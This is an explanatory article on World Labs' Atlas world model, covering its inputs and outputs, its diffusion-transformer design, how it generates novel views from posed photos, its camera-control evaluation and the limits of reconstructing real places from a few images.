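# World Labs' Atlas for 3D reconstruction and robot simulation

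## What Atlas is and how World Labs presented it

Atlas is a generative AI model that makes images, video and 3D scenes of real or invented places. World Labs, a San Francisco company that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded in 2024, announced it on 1 September 2026. The company calls it a world model, meaning an AI model that represents an environment and predicts how it looks or how it changes when something acts in it.

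Atlas accepts text, images, camera positions and distance measurements, and it treats a video as a sequence of images. It returns new images, video, distance measurements and 3D scenes. World Labs trained it from scratch as one neural network for all of these jobs, a transformer (the design behind chatbots) that builds up each picture by removing noise step by step. The launch post, World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), lists four uses:

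- Camera-controlled generation: the user supplies one or more images and a camera path, and Atlas produces images or up to a minute of 1440p video along that path.
- Spatial reconstruction: from one to dozens of photos of a real place, Atlas produces views from new positions as well as an explicit 3D scene.
- Space-time simulation: Atlas takes in video of an event and shows it from angles where no camera stood. World Labs files robot simulation under this heading too.
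- Image generation: Atlas makes pictures and 360-degree panoramas from text.

World Labs called Atlas "a major step forward" on making new views from a few photos, which it described as a decades-old problem in computer vision, and claimed better results than models built only for 3D reconstruction. It also treated video-making and reconstruction as the same operation with different amounts of input: "the more it sees, the less it imagines." Given one photo of a house, Atlas has to invent most of the surroundings, which may suit a film-maker, but someone who wants to reproduce the actual house can supply more photos.

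The list puts robots in the space-time entry, along with visual effects for film. For a robot that moves through a building, World Labs wrote that Atlas generates the images and distance readings the robot's sensors would pick up, because for robotics "reconstruction is only half the job". For a robot that handles objects, the company wrote only that Atlas "aids in building a simulation". World Labs published evaluation numbers for camera-controlled generation and 3D reconstruction, but supported the robot uses with demonstrations.

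### The basic terms, in one kitchen

Suppose someone photographs a kitchen with a phone, in order to test a robot that will put mugs away in a cupboard.

Each photo has a camera pose, which is the camera's position and orientation in 3D space, such as by the sink, at chest height, tilted down towards the counter. World Labs uses the term "spatial context" for the set of inputs Atlas conditions on, meaning the inputs that shape each output. Every image in the spatial context has a camera pose, so it is similar to a floor plan with each photo pinned where the photographer stood and turned the way the phone faced. A novel view is an image of the scene from a camera pose where nobody took a photo, such as the kitchen from the top of the fridge.

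A depth map is an image in which each pixel stores the distance to the visible surface instead of its colour. The mug might be at 80 centimetres and the wall behind it at two metres. Depth maps from several camera poses combine into a point cloud, a set of points with 3D coordinates that samples the surfaces of the scene.

Up close, a point cloud has gaps between the points. Gaussian splats avoid this by representing a 3D scene as many soft, coloured, semi-transparent ellipsoids, which a computer can draw quickly from any angle. But splats only represent how a scene looks, so a simulated mug would fall through a counter made of them. The release post for World Labs' earlier world model, *Marble* (2025), describes a separate export for physics simulation, a collision mesh (World Labs writes "collider mesh"). This is a simplified surface of connected triangles that a physics engine, the software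 that calculates how things fall and bump, uses to work out where objects touch.

The robot's policy is the program, usually a neural network, that turns the robot's observations into actions. For example, it might take a camera image of the mug and output a command to move the gripper two centimetres left. A rollout is one run of a policy on a task, from start to success or failure, such as one attempt to shelve the mug.

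Real-to-Sim means building a simulation from recordings of a real place or task, in this case the phone photos. The sim-to-real gap is the drop in performance when a policy moves from simulation to the real world. For example, a robot might shelve nine of ten mugs in simulation but only six of ten real ones, because the real mugs are wet. World Labs also has a robot manipulation system that goes from the real world to simulation and back, the R2S2R (real-to-sim-to-real) engine, which came from the robotics company SceniX.

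### Why capture and simulation cost so much

The usual way to turn photos into a 3D scene is photogrammetry. Software finds the same point, such as a corner of the cupboard, in several photos and triangulates its position from the camera poses. It can't triangulate a surface that appears in only one photo, and it finds few points to match on a plain white wall. So a careful operator takes hundreds of overlapping pictures and often has to come back for the parts that failed. World Labs wrote in the launch post that scanning large spaces traditionally requires "elaborate and expensive equipment". Its demonstration used 24 frames of phone video from each of two large environments.

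In a thread that johnsutor (2026) opened on the discussion site Hacker News on launch day, the user jcjohns, a self-described World Labs co-founder who is almost certainly Justin Johnson, answered questions about Atlas. jcjohns wrote that photos of a single space still need to show some of the same objects, or software cannot work out the camera poses. Another participant asked whether Atlas could replace photogrammetry where accuracy matters, but got no reply.

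Building a simulator by hand is expensive because of the labour. Contrary Research's *World Labs*, a company profile written for investors, describes teams that model, texture and assemble each scene manually. With the game engine Unreal Engine, they often make the basic shapes in another program, refine the detail and textures, then import everything. For the kitchen, they would have to do this for the counter, the cupboard, the taps and every mug. For a robot simulation, somebody also has to specify where the cupboard door hinges and how heavy and slippery the mug is.

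Developers also can't download such scenes in bulk. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), a June post, describes 3D data with explicit geometry, material properties and physical annotations as "orders of magnitude scarcer" than the internet video used to train video models. It adds that simulating rigid objects, soft objects, fluids and cloth together costs orders of magnitude more than simulating one kind alone. World Labs has a commercial interest in these claims because it sells an alternative. World Labs' *Announcing the World API* (2026), an earlier product announcement, also describes older 3D workflows as "slow, expensive, or out of reach". The company gave no prices for the older methods in the June post or at the Atlas launch, so the size of the saving is hard to judge, though some saving seems likely.

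### Renderers, simulators and planners

The June post also sorts world models into three kinds, and it is the best guide to what World Labs thinks Atlas is. It starts with a loop from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and reward. An agent, such as a robot, takes an action that changes the state of the world, which is a complete description of every object, position, velocity and property at that moment. The agent never sees the state itself, so it chooses its next action from observations, such as the pixels from a camera. Each kind of world model outputs a different part of this loop.

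A renderer outputs observations, meaning pixels for human eyes, and visual quality matters most. World Labs put Google's Genie 3 in this group, along with its own RTFM, a model from October 2025 that generates video in real time as the user moves about. A renderer has no explicit 3D structure behind the picture, so the buildings in a generated drone shot may look flawless from above but become incoherent when someone tries to drive through the streets below.

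A simulator outputs state that other programs will compute on, so its geometry has to be accurate and its objects have to obey Newton's laws. Architects and game developers can use such a model, and robot policies can be trained in it.

Given an observation and a goal, a planner outputs the actions an agent should take next. The mug-shelving robot's policy is a planner in this sense.

World Labs argued that simulators matter most of the three. Renderers are commercially far ahead, but in the company's view they "cannot be trusted to design a building or train a robot" because their makers optimise for what looks plausible. Planners had produced impressive robot videos, but almost all came from tightly constrained laboratory setups. The company also warned that AI-generated geometry can look correct even when its surfaces pass through one another or its scale is wrong, which makes the simulated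 physics nonsense. This danger also applies to World Labs' own products.

In the Hacker News thread, after a participant complained that "world model" had lost its meaning, Johnson described Atlas as "somewhere between renderer and simulator". Like a renderer, it produces convincing images of a scene that keeps its shape as the camera moves, but it can also supply 3D geometry for a simulation. It "isn't natively a planner" because it does not choose a robot's actions, though developers can use its simulations to help train a separate planner model.

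In *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas*, Rubloff contrasted Atlas with RTFM, which generated each frame directly from earlier frames and had no explicit geometry, whereas Atlas works with depth maps as well as images. Johnson made a similar comparison with Genie 3, which takes keyboard commands and outputs only pixels, while Atlas takes camera poses and can output 3D for game engines and simulators. The 3D output is optional, however, and Johnson noted that many of the results in the launch post are generated frames with no explicit 3D representation.

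The word "simulator" is harder to defend when it comes to physics. In the same comment, Johnson defined simulators as models that "predict how the world responds to actions". Atlas can predict what a camera will see after it moves. But predicting how a mug will move when pushed requires knowing its weight and its friction against the counter, and none of the outputs World Labs lists for Atlas (images, depth maps, point clouds, splats) records either. Atlas can handle some motion, such as cars driving through a generated city, but Johnson called this an area the company plans to improve. Geometry and camera images may be most of what a simulation needs for a robot that only has to find its way around, but simulating a robot that picks things up also requires a physics engine.

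### From Marble to AMD

World Labs raised roughly $1 billion as an independent company, according to *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li’s physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion* (Oreskovic, 2026). Fei-Fei Li was already well known for creating ImageNet, a huge image database that helped make modern deep learning possible. Marble, the company's earlier world model, opened to everyone on 12 November 2025. It turns text, images, video or rough 3D layouts into 3D worlds, which users can export as Gaussian splats, meshes or video. At the Atlas launch, World Labs said that Atlas would power future versions of Marble.

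World Labs pushed into robotics in the summer of 2026, announcing the purchase of SceniX on 21 July. World Labs (2026) gave no price and little detail about the technology, but explained the purchase by saying that a robot has to perceive the space around it, understand how objects move and anticipate the consequences of its actions. The company published its account of the R2S2R engine a week later, according to the dates in *Research & Insights*, its index of posts, and launched Atlas five weeks after that. It therefore already had a system for simulating the objects robots handle when it launched Atlas, which may be why it wrote that Atlas "aids in" such simulations and did not claim that Atlas produces them alone.

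Atlas went into early access with selected partners on 1 September. On 28 September World Labs signed an agreement to join AMD, which competes with Nvidia in AI processors, in an all-stock deal worth $8.2 billion. World Labs (2026) said the two companies had been working together since 2025 to train and run its models on AMD hardware. They expected to close the deal by the end of the year.

World Labs released Atlas to the public on 12 November 2026. A day later, Zhang (2026) reported in *李飞飞最新世界模型正式开放，我用它一句话造出重庆山城*, for the Chinese technology site ifanr, that Atlas now had a web app and an interface for developers. World Labs' home page promotes Atlas mainly for creative work. The uses it lists are reconstructing scenes from photos, planning camera paths, laying out worlds and converting splats into meshes for games, with a connection to the 3D program Blender. The page does not promote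 Atlas for robot simulation.

AMD announced on Monday 16 November that it had completed its acquisition of World Labs, seven weeks after the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026). Li is now AMD's chief scientist and an executive vice president, reporting to its chief executive, Lisa Su. Under the September agreement, Johnson and Ben Mildenhall were to keep leading the World Labs team with Li. The team will continue its work on models and will also work with AMD's engineers so that what it learns can shape the company's future chips, software and systems, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026), which draws on AMD's press release.

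## How Atlas generates new views from photos placed in space

Suppose the kitchen's owner has four phone photos and wants to see the room from the top of the fridge. Going by the launch post from World Labs, Atlas makes that view as follows:

1. Each photo gets a camera pose, from software or from the user.
2. Atlas encodes the photos and their poses into the spatial context.
3. The user requests an image or a depth map at a new pose, in this case on top of the fridge, looking down.
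4. Atlas starts with random noise and removes it in stages, drawing on the context each time, until a picture of the kitchen from that pose remains.
5. The new picture joins the sequence, so later pictures can match it.

The last step matters for anything Atlas makes up. If the fridge view contains an invented chair, the next view depends on that image as well as on the four photos. In johnsutor's Hacker News thread, a participant asked whether such a chair would still be there after the camera turned away and back. Johnson said it would, and that this consistency was one of the main goals.

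World Labs calls the design a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer". Each of the four words names a separate choice.

### Multimodal and autoregressive: one sequence for every task

A multimodal network handles several kinds of data, in this case text, images, camera poses and depth maps.

An autoregressive network produces its outputs one at a time, each conditioned on what came earlier in the sequence, as a chatbot does with word fragments. In Atlas, an element of the sequence can be a whole image, and World Labs treats each task as a different kind of sequence, with inputs before outputs. For image generation, the sequence is text followed by an image. For novel view synthesis, it is photos with poses followed by an image at a new pose. A 3D reconstruction starts with video frames followed by their depth maps.

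World Labs published no equations with the launch post, but autoregressive models have a standard form. Call the images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and their camera poses $c_1, \dots, c_N$. If the first $K$ images are the user's photos, the probability of a set of new views is

$$p(x_{K+1}, \dots, x_N \mid x_1, \dots, x_K, c_1, \dots, c_N) = \prod_{i=K+1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, c_1, \dots, c_i)$$

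The formula multiplies the probability of the first new view given the photos by the probability of the second given the photos and the first, and so on. In the kitchen example, $K$ is 4, so the fridge view is $x_5$ and a view from the doorway might be $x_6$.

This form assumes that a view doesn't depend on poses the user requests later. That seems safe for a kitchen where nothing moves, since the room looks the same from the fridge wherever the camera goes next. Mistakes can also spread from one view to another. If the fridge view misplaces the window, the doorway view is conditioned on the misplaced window along with the real photos.

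### Diffusion: from noise to a picture

World Labs says Atlas is a rectified flow model, a type of diffusion model. Diffusion models learn to turn noise into an image gradually. Image models need a method like this because they can't assign a probability to every possible image and pick one, as a chatbot can with the next word fragment. The standard training rule for rectified flow uses a straight path between noise and data.

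Take a training image $x$ and a grid of random numbers $\varepsilon$ of the same size, and mix them in proportions set by a time $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,\varepsilon + t\,x$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is pure noise and at $t=1$ it is the image. Along the way it changes at a constant velocity, $x - \varepsilon$. During training the network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture, the time and the context $C$ (the earlier images and all the poses so far, including the new one), and the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to bring its output close to that velocity:

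$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\, \lVert v_\theta(z_t, t, C) - (x - \varepsilon) \rVert^2$$

When someone requests a new view there is no $x$ to aim at. The model starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity in a few steps of size $\Delta t$:

$$z_{t+\Delta t} = z_t + \Delta t \; v_\theta(z_t, t, C)$$

For example, a pixel that starts at −0.4 and should end at 0.8 has a velocity of 1.2. Each of four steps of 0.25 adds 0.3, so the pixel goes through −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.8.

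Although the path is straight, the network takes it in small steps because several different pictures may fit the context, and its first prediction can't identify which one it will end up with. The training rule makes the best first prediction point towards their average. If the corner behind the fridge could hold a chair or a bin, one full step would give a blur of both. After a few small steps, the half-finished picture leans towards one of them, and the later predictions follow it. Extra photos of the corner rule out some of the candidates, which may be why, as World Labs put it, Atlas imagines less the more it sees.

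World Labs says the number of steps trades speed against quality. When asked in johnsutor's thread how long a generation takes, Johnson gave no figure because the time also depends on context size, image resolution and hardware. Ideally, Johnson said, users would try out ideas in a semi-interactive mode, then do a longer offline run for the final version. Two months later, on 5 November, World Labs announced Frameboy, which it described as "Atlas in Real-time" and as a way to explore worlds interactively.

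Atlas is a latent diffusion model. An encoder first compresses each image into a smaller grid of numbers, the model removes noise from that grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. The $x$ in the equations is then the compressed image. World Labs also says Atlas "can make use of" standard refinements, including distillation and classifier-free guidance. Distillation trains a faster model to do in a few steps what the original does in many. In classifier-free guidance, the model predicts the velocity with and without the user's conditions and exaggerates the difference, so that the output follows the conditions more closely. World Labs does not say in its launch post which of these it used for the released results.

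### Transformer: how the new picture draws on the old ones

The transformer is the network that computes the velocity. It splits its data into small pieces called tokens. Its central operation, attention, computes how relevant the other tokens are to each token, then mixes their contents, weighted by relevance. So a patch of counter in the fridge view can take most of its information from the photo patches that show the same counter.

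World Labs' *RTFM* (2025), the post on its earlier real-time model, explains this mechanism more fully than the Atlas post. RTFM was also an autoregressive diffusion transformer. It converted its input frames into intermediate results (the "KV cache") and read from them through attention whenever it drew a new frame. The company described the cache as an implicit representation of the world. RTFM learned from video how to draw shadows and reflections, which programmers write rules for in a conventional 3D renderer. Atlas can use the same kind of cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess every old image for each new one.

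### Where the camera poses come from

Users don't have to measure where they stood when they took each photo. In johnsutor's thread, Johnson said Atlas can generate 3D from images with no pose information attached as long as they are "poseable", which for photos of one real space means they overlap as described earlier. For example, software can work out how the camera moved between two kitchen photos if both show the sink, but not if one shows the sink and the other shows only the opposite wall. Johnson didn't specify whether Atlas itself predicts the poses or a separate program does it first.

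An error in placing the photos probably carries through to the output. Atlas receives each photo with a stated position, so if the software places one kitchen photo half a metre too far left, that photo will be inconsistent with the others. The launch post includes no test of how well Atlas handles wrong poses.

Alternatively, the user can place the images by hand, in which case they don't have to show the same place. World Labs demonstrated this with pairs of unrelated images. The user positions both in 3D space, and Atlas generates doorways, hallways and nooks that connect them. For the company's one-minute demonstration video, according to Johnson, the team positioned seven unrelated images in space and had Atlas interpolate between them along a camera path that a person had specified.

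This is a useful way to design a film set, but the same operation can mislead someone reconstructing a real building. If the photos of a house leave out the corridor between two rooms, and the user guesses how far apart the rooms are, Atlas can produce a convincing corridor that doesn't exist.

### The limit on context, and how to work around it

World Labs says Atlas can use "over a hundred" input images, which is enough for a kitchen but not for a city. In johnsutor's thread, a participant asked what it would take to tag every photo ever taken with its position and build a 3D model of the whole world. The user keunhong, who identified as the Atlas project lead, answered that Atlas has limits on context length similar to those of chatbots and video models.

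The limit comes largely from the amount of computation attention requires. If each new frame attends to every earlier frame, frame 1,000 takes about a thousand times as much attention computation as the first, and the whole run needs roughly 500,000 frame-to-frame comparisons. In its RTFM post, World Labs calculated that a real-time model with an ordinary video architecture would need more than 100,000 tokens per second for interactive 4K video at 60 frames per second, and a context of well over 100 million tokens to keep the world consistent for an hour. The company called that neither feasible nor economically viable on current hardware.

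RTFM avoided this growth in computation by using only some of the stored frames for each new view. Each frame had a pose, so when a user asked for a new view, the system could fetch the frames taken nearby and build a context from them. World Labs calls this "context juggling". If the system used only 20 frames each time, the same thousand frames would need at most 20,000 comparisons. When the user walked back into the kitchen after an hour elsewhere, the system could fetch the old kitchen frames.

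Camera poses make this possible because they provide an index to the images. For a view of the sink, the useful images are mostly the ones taken near it, whereas in a long conversation it's hard to know in advance which old sentence will matter next. Distance is an imperfect guide, since a nearby photo may face the wrong way and a distant one may show the sink through a door. If the selection leaves out the only frame that shows a chair the model invented, the chair could change or vanish.

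The project lead wrote that the same approach applies to Atlas, and that with clever management of the context, someone "could potentially" build a model of the entire world. World Labs has shown nothing close to that scale. In the launch post, the company describes the choice of context mainly as a way to give people creative control over which images to use and where to put them.

### Camera poses and Genie's controls

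In johnsutor's thread, Johnson listed input among the biggest differences between Google's Genie 3, which takes keyboard commands, and Atlas, which takes camera poses. A model controlled by keys has to learn how key presses, the state of the world and the pixels relate to one another. Google DeepMind (2024) described this problem for the earlier Genie 2, which had to learn that the arrow keys should move a robot and not the trees or clouds.

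Atlas users can specify a camera pose, which is a position in a fixed coordinate system, so they can request a view from 1.2 metres above the counter or return to exactly the same spot later. Google's Genie uses relative controls instead. *Get started with Project Genie*, the help page for its public web app, lists the W, A, S and D keys for moving, the spacebar for jumping or ascending and the arrow keys for turning the camera. Each session lasts 60 seconds. Pressing W moves the character forward from its current position by a distance that the model determines.

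Johnson also argued that poses give the user more influence over what the world contains. An Atlas user can place a photo around a corner to decide what appears there, while a Genie 3 user had a starting image and a text prompt but no clear way to do this.

Google has since released Genie 4, which weakens part of this argument. Google announced the model on 28 October, when only selected testers had access (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*). It opened Genie 4 to Google AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*) and to developers a day later, with worlds at 720p and real-time controls (Google, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*). According to Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, users can now type instructions while the world is running to move the camera, add characters or change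 the weather. The model also generates sound, and Google's Gemini models help it plan sequences of events.

A Genie user now has more control than Johnson described, but the new control works through language. Google DeepMind does not mention camera poses as an input on the product page. Even in its robotics experiment, a Gemini model plans the task and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions. The company also warns that details can drift during a session, that the model supports about a minute of continuous interaction, and that it cannot reproduce real locations with perfect accuracy. Atlas's input is still better suited to rebuilding a real kitchen.

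Genie's approach has its own advantage, though, because an instruction can describe an event as well as a viewpoint. A user can type "The cupboard door swings open" into Genie 4, but can't express that with a camera pose.

### The camera-control test

World Labs compared Atlas with five video generators on how well they follow a camera path, but its launch post includes no comparison with any version of Genie. Google researchers interviewed for heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* considered direct comparisons between world models hardly possible because companies use the term for such different things.

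Each trial used one input image and a sequence of one to three camera moves from film-making, such as a pan (the camera turns on the spot), a truck (it slides sideways) or a crane (it rises or sinks). Human raters from outside the company judged which of two videos better followed the intended path. World Labs reported these results:

| Rival model | Share of votes for Atlas |
|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 75% |
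| Gemini Omni Flash | 81% |
| Happy Horse 1.1 | 86% |
| FLUX 3 | 93% |
| Seedance 2.5 | 94% |

World Labs gave Atlas the exact camera path in its own format. The other models don't accept camera paths directly, so World Labs described the moves to them in text, using standard film terms. An instruction to truck right and then crane up doesn't specify how far or how fast, so a model that follows it perfectly may still miss the path the raters had in mind. World Labs acknowledges that better prompts, or prompts combining text with other media, might have helped some of the other models. It chose text because that is the most common way to describe camera moves to such models.

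World Labs also reported that Atlas's lead grows as the paths become more complex. That could mean Atlas is better at complex paths, but the unequal inputs would also produce a growing lead, since a sentence describing three moves omits more detail than a sentence describing one. The published chart has only one figure per rival, so it can't separate the two explanations.

The post does not give the number of raters or trials, but this is a smaller problem than the inputs. Even with only 20 independent votes, a 75% share would have a 95% margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so the low end would still be above half. Votes on the same image are not fully independent, but the direction of the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Rubloff pointed out that all the published figures are World Labs' own measurements, though outside raters cast the votes.

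The test therefore suggests that a film-maker who needs a particular camera path will probably get closer to it with Atlas than by describing it to one of these five models. It is weaker evidence that Atlas is the better underlying model. A fairer test of that would use rivals that also accept camera poses. World Labs also describes the control as "pixel-perfect", which a preference vote can't establish. Testing that would require recovering the camera poses from the generated frames and measuring how far they are from the requested ones, in centimetres and degrees. The launch post doesn't include this measurement, which would be more useful than the votes for robot simulation.

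### What World Labs left undisclosed at launch

Rubloff noted that World Labs published no paper, model card (a standard summary of a model's training and limits) or code alongside the September post. The post gives the type of architecture but not the number of parameters, the computing power used for training or the contents of the training data, which World Labs described only as a "large diverse corpus of multimodal data".

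Outsiders have had to guess at the rest. In johnsutor's thread, a self-described World Labs customer suspected that the company uses existing 3D assets, because a vendor of 3D models for AI had named World Labs as a client in a webinar. This is plausible because computer-made scenes come with exact camera poses and depth maps, but it is hearsay, and World Labs didn't confirm it in the thread.

The training data matters for judging the demonstrations. World Labs rebuilt Stanford's Main Quad from photos, for example, but the site is famous and has many pictures online. If some of them were in the training data, part of the apparent reconstruction could be memorization, and an ordinary kitchen would be a harder test.

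World Labs also expects Atlas to keep improving with more computing power. The company trained increasingly large models during development and reported that each new level of compute brought new capabilities. The post contains no graph of quality against compute, so outsiders can't check how quickly quality improved or whether the improvement had begun to slow.

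## Rebuilding a scene in 3D from a few photos

A photo records the direction of everything the camera saw, but not the distance. What looks like a cupboard door in a kitchen photo could be a real door four metres away or a half-size picture of one two metres away, and the pixels would be the same. So a single photo fits infinitely many 3D scenes. More photos rule out most of them, but with only a few, much of the scene is still ambiguous.

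### What a few photos leave open

Hidden surfaces are the simplest case. Zhang gives the example of a living-room photo that doesn't show the back of the sofa, so Atlas has to guess what is there. Better software can improve the guess, but only another photo can show what the back actually looks like.

Even a visible surface can be hard to place. Suppose someone takes two kitchen photos facing the same way, from positions $B$ metres apart sideways. A point at depth $Z$ shifts between the two photos by

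$$s = \frac{fB}{Z}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. Software measures the shift and solves for $Z$. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and photos 10 centimetres apart, a cupboard four metres away shifts by 25 pixels. If the software measures 24 instead, it puts the cupboard at 4.17 metres, 17 centimetres too far back. With photos a metre apart the shift is 250 pixels, and the same one-pixel mistake costs less than two centimetres.

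Photos taken from widely spaced positions give better depth, but they overlap less and the parts they share look more different, so the software finds fewer points to match. With hundreds of photos, neighbouring ones are easy to match and distant ones make the depth accurate, but with only four, you have to give up either easy matching or accurate depth.

Doubling both $B$ and $Z$ in the formula leaves the shift unchanged, so photos alone can't determine a room's size. A doll's-house kitchen would produce the same pictures as a full-size one if the camera and its movements were scaled down in proportion. Somebody has to supply a real length, or the model has to estimate one from objects of familiar size, such as kitchen counters.

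World Labs' products seem to give approximate sizes. Rubloff wrote in *World Labs Releases Marble Update* that scenes from the company's earlier model now come out "roughly scaled and grounded by default", which should save robot developers some manual adjustment. A participant in johnsutor's Hacker News thread asked whether Atlas could keep to exact dimensions, such as 8-by-5-foot walls with paintings of known sizes, but got no answer.

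Measuring the real room solves part of this. Suppose a doorway is 80 centimetres wide in reality and 76 in the reconstruction. Multiplying every coordinate by 80/76 corrects the whole scene if the error is the same everywhere, but not if Atlas has stretched one end of the room. Someone with a floor plan could also use Chisel, a tool in the Atlas web app. According to Zhang, the user first lays out walls and furniture as simple 3D shapes, and Atlas then adds the materials and lighting. A World Labs developer demonstrated that the walls stay in place while the style changes, though Zhang didn't check any dimensions.

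### From fitting each scene to learning from many

Photogrammetry deals with these ambiguities by demanding more photos. So did the two methods that largely replaced it for realistic views.

The first was NeRF (neural radiance field), which Ben Mildenhall, later a World Labs co-founder, helped invent in 2020. It trains a small neural network for a single scene. Given a position and a viewing direction, the network outputs a colour and a density, and training adjusts it until the pictures it produces match the photos. Gaussian splatting followed in 2023 and fits splats to the photos instead of a network. fVDB's *Reconstructing a Gaussian Splat Radiance Field and High Quality Mesh* lists the usual inputs as photos with camera poses, the camera's focal length and optical centre, and a sparse set of 3D points. Over thousands of rounds, software moves, stretches and recolours the splats until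 they reproduce the photos.

Both methods build each new scene from scratch, using only the photos. With three photos, the software can match all three perfectly and still get the room wrong. For example, it may leave a smear of cupboard-coloured splats in mid-air that looks like a cupboard from one camera but not from anywhere else. Only photos from more angles would expose the mistake. UploadVR's *marble turns an image into a webxr volumetric scene in minutes* reports that two such systems, Meta's Horizon Hyperscape and Varjo Teleport, need hundreds of frames and hours of processing.

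Learned reconstruction does most of that work in advance. Developers train one network on many scenes, and it can then predict a 3D point directly for each pixel in new photos. During training, the network learns that floors are usually flat and that a wall continues behind a fridge, so it can give a sensible depth even for a plain white wall. Researchers have built many specialist models for this in recent years. World Labs claims that Atlas beats the best open-source ones, and the next section examines its error figures. Atlas can also generate the parts that the photos miss.

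The photos are still ambiguous, and the network resolves the ambiguity with whatever was typical in its training data. This works well for an ordinary kitchen but probably less well for a floor with an unexpected slope or a wall covered in mirrors. When photogrammetry fails, it tends to leave a hole, while a learned model can produce a clean surface in the wrong place.

### The cottage and the Main Quad

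World Labs gave two examples in its launch post that show how the balance between evidence and invention changes as photos are added. The first is a garden with two houses. Atlas produced an aerial view of it from one, two and then three photos, and World Labs described the results as follows:

| Photos supplied | Accurate, according to World Labs | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| Garden | The visible garden | Everything else |
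| Garden and cottage | Garden and cottage | The house to the left |
| Garden, cottage and main house | The entire scene | Nothing mentioned |

The third photo helped because it showed the missing house. If it had shown the garden instead, the house in the reconstruction would presumably still have been made up. World Labs says that Atlas "typically gives faithful reconstructions" from as few as two or three images, but that can only be true for the parts of a scene those images show.

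"The entire scene" also seems overstated. The first photo was taken at ground level, and if the other two were as well, none of them showed the far slopes of the roofs or the ground behind the houses. Atlas must have filled in any of these that appear in the aerial view. The post mentions no real aerial photo for comparison, so a reader can't tell how accurate those parts are.

In the second example, World Labs reconstructed Stanford University's Main Quad, a large group of stone buildings with arcades, courtyards and a church. It started with the grassy main entrance and ended with the mosaics on the front of Memorial Church. Atlas received two to twenty-five photos, all taken from ground level, and produced camera paths far above the campus.

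The photos show the lawn, the fronts of the buildings and the mosaics well, but they show much less of the roofs, which take up a good part of any view from the air. If a building's eaves are eight metres up and the photographer holds the phone at 1.6 metres, the line of sight to the eaves from ten metres away rises at about 33 degrees, so a roof with a gentler slope doesn't appear in the photo at all. A roof with a 20-degree slope only comes into view from about 18 metres back, and then as a thin strip. The slope on the far side stays hidden however far back the photographer goes.

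Invented parts may still be correct. Roofs are often symmetrical, so copying the visible slope to the hidden side is likely to be right, and if the training data included Stanford, it may have included aerial pictures of it. But the ground-level photos provide no evidence for the invented parts, and World Labs didn't say in the post which parts of the aerial views were invented. It also didn't break down the results between two and twenty-five photos, so the example can't show how many the site needs.

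In other examples, Atlas worked from single photos and made up the back of a robot and a lawn beside a swimming pool, according to World Labs. A participant in johnsutor's thread explored the worlds on the company's site and noticed that some objects, including a drum set and a vending machine, were flat layers that couldn't be examined from another angle. Nobody from World Labs replied. The objects may be flat because the model had a good view of their fronts but very little information about their sides.

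To copy a real room, it is therefore better to aim for full coverage than for a particular number of photos. According to Zhang, Viewfinder, the web app's reconstruction tool, takes up to 64 inputs, while World Labs says the model can use more than a hundred. Sixty-four should be plenty for a kitchen if some of them show uninteresting places where a robot may have to go, such as the floor behind the island and the space under the table.

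### Depth for what was seen, or a complete scene

In johnsutor's thread, a participant asked whether Atlas could rebuild separate parts of a large area and leave a "fog of war" in between, the video-game term for parts of a map that the player hasn't explored yet. Johnson replied that Atlas can work in different modes:

- Depth only: Atlas predicts a depth for each pixel of the input photos and nothing for surfaces that are hidden or out of frame. Johnson suggested that a developer could build the fog-of-war view from this.
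- Completion: Atlas joins the views together and invents whatever is missing, so that the scene has no gaps.

A depth-only result can still be wrong, because Atlas predicts the depth of each visible pixel rather than measuring it. But at least a photo shows that something is there, and the user can see from the holes where the photos provide no evidence.

A robot team needs to know whether completion mode has filled in the unseen parts of its scene. Suppose the kitchen photos show three sides of an island and the team wants to know whether a delivery robot can drive all the way round. Completion mode might put clear floor on the fourth side, where the real kitchen has a step. The robot would then get round every time in simulation but fall down the step in the real kitchen. A less serious error would be an invented cabinet that makes a usable route look blocked. The depth-only version leaves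 a hole on the fourth side, so the team can keep the robot out of that area or take another photo.

Invented detail matters much less if the team wants to train a robot for kitchens in general. A policy that has to work in thousands of homes benefits from practice in many plausible kitchens, and it makes little difference whether a particular corner is real. Invented detail is a problem when someone uses the scene to draw conclusions about one real building.

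Atlas seems to fill in unseen parts of a 3D scene by default. World Labs writes in the launch post that it "fills in regions that no camera ever saw", whether it starts from a single image or from a video of a real space. It then fills any remaining gaps when it makes the splats. Zhang lists video and splats as Viewfinder's outputs, and *World Labs Atlas for 3D world creation* (Foroudian, 2026) adds individual frames. Neither source mentions depth maps, so web app users may not have access to the depth-only mode, though developers may have more options.

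World Labs doesn't describe any output that marks the invented regions, either in its launch post or on its current home page, and Zhang doesn't list one among the exports. This could matter well beyond robotics. One participant in johnsutor's thread expected police to use Atlas for crime-scene videos that convince jurors "despite being pure fabrication". A map of which surfaces the photos showed would offer some protection, and a team that can get the depth maps could make one with the same geometry that turns a depth map into a point cloud.

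### From depth map to point cloud

Software converts a depth map into 3D points one pixel at a time. World Labs didn't publish a formula for this step, but the standard one, for an ordinary camera without lens distortion, is

$$X = d \, R \, K^{-1} \begin{bmatrix} u \\ v \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} + t$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the pixel's column and row, and $X$ is the resulting 3D point. $K$ is a small matrix that holds the focal length and the centre of the image, and its inverse turns the pixel into a direction. The depth $d$ sets how far along that direction the point lies. It is measured straight ahead from the camera, so it is slightly shorter than the slanting line to a point off to one side. The camera pose then places the point in the room, using the rotation $R$, which describes which way the camera faces, and the camera's position $t$.

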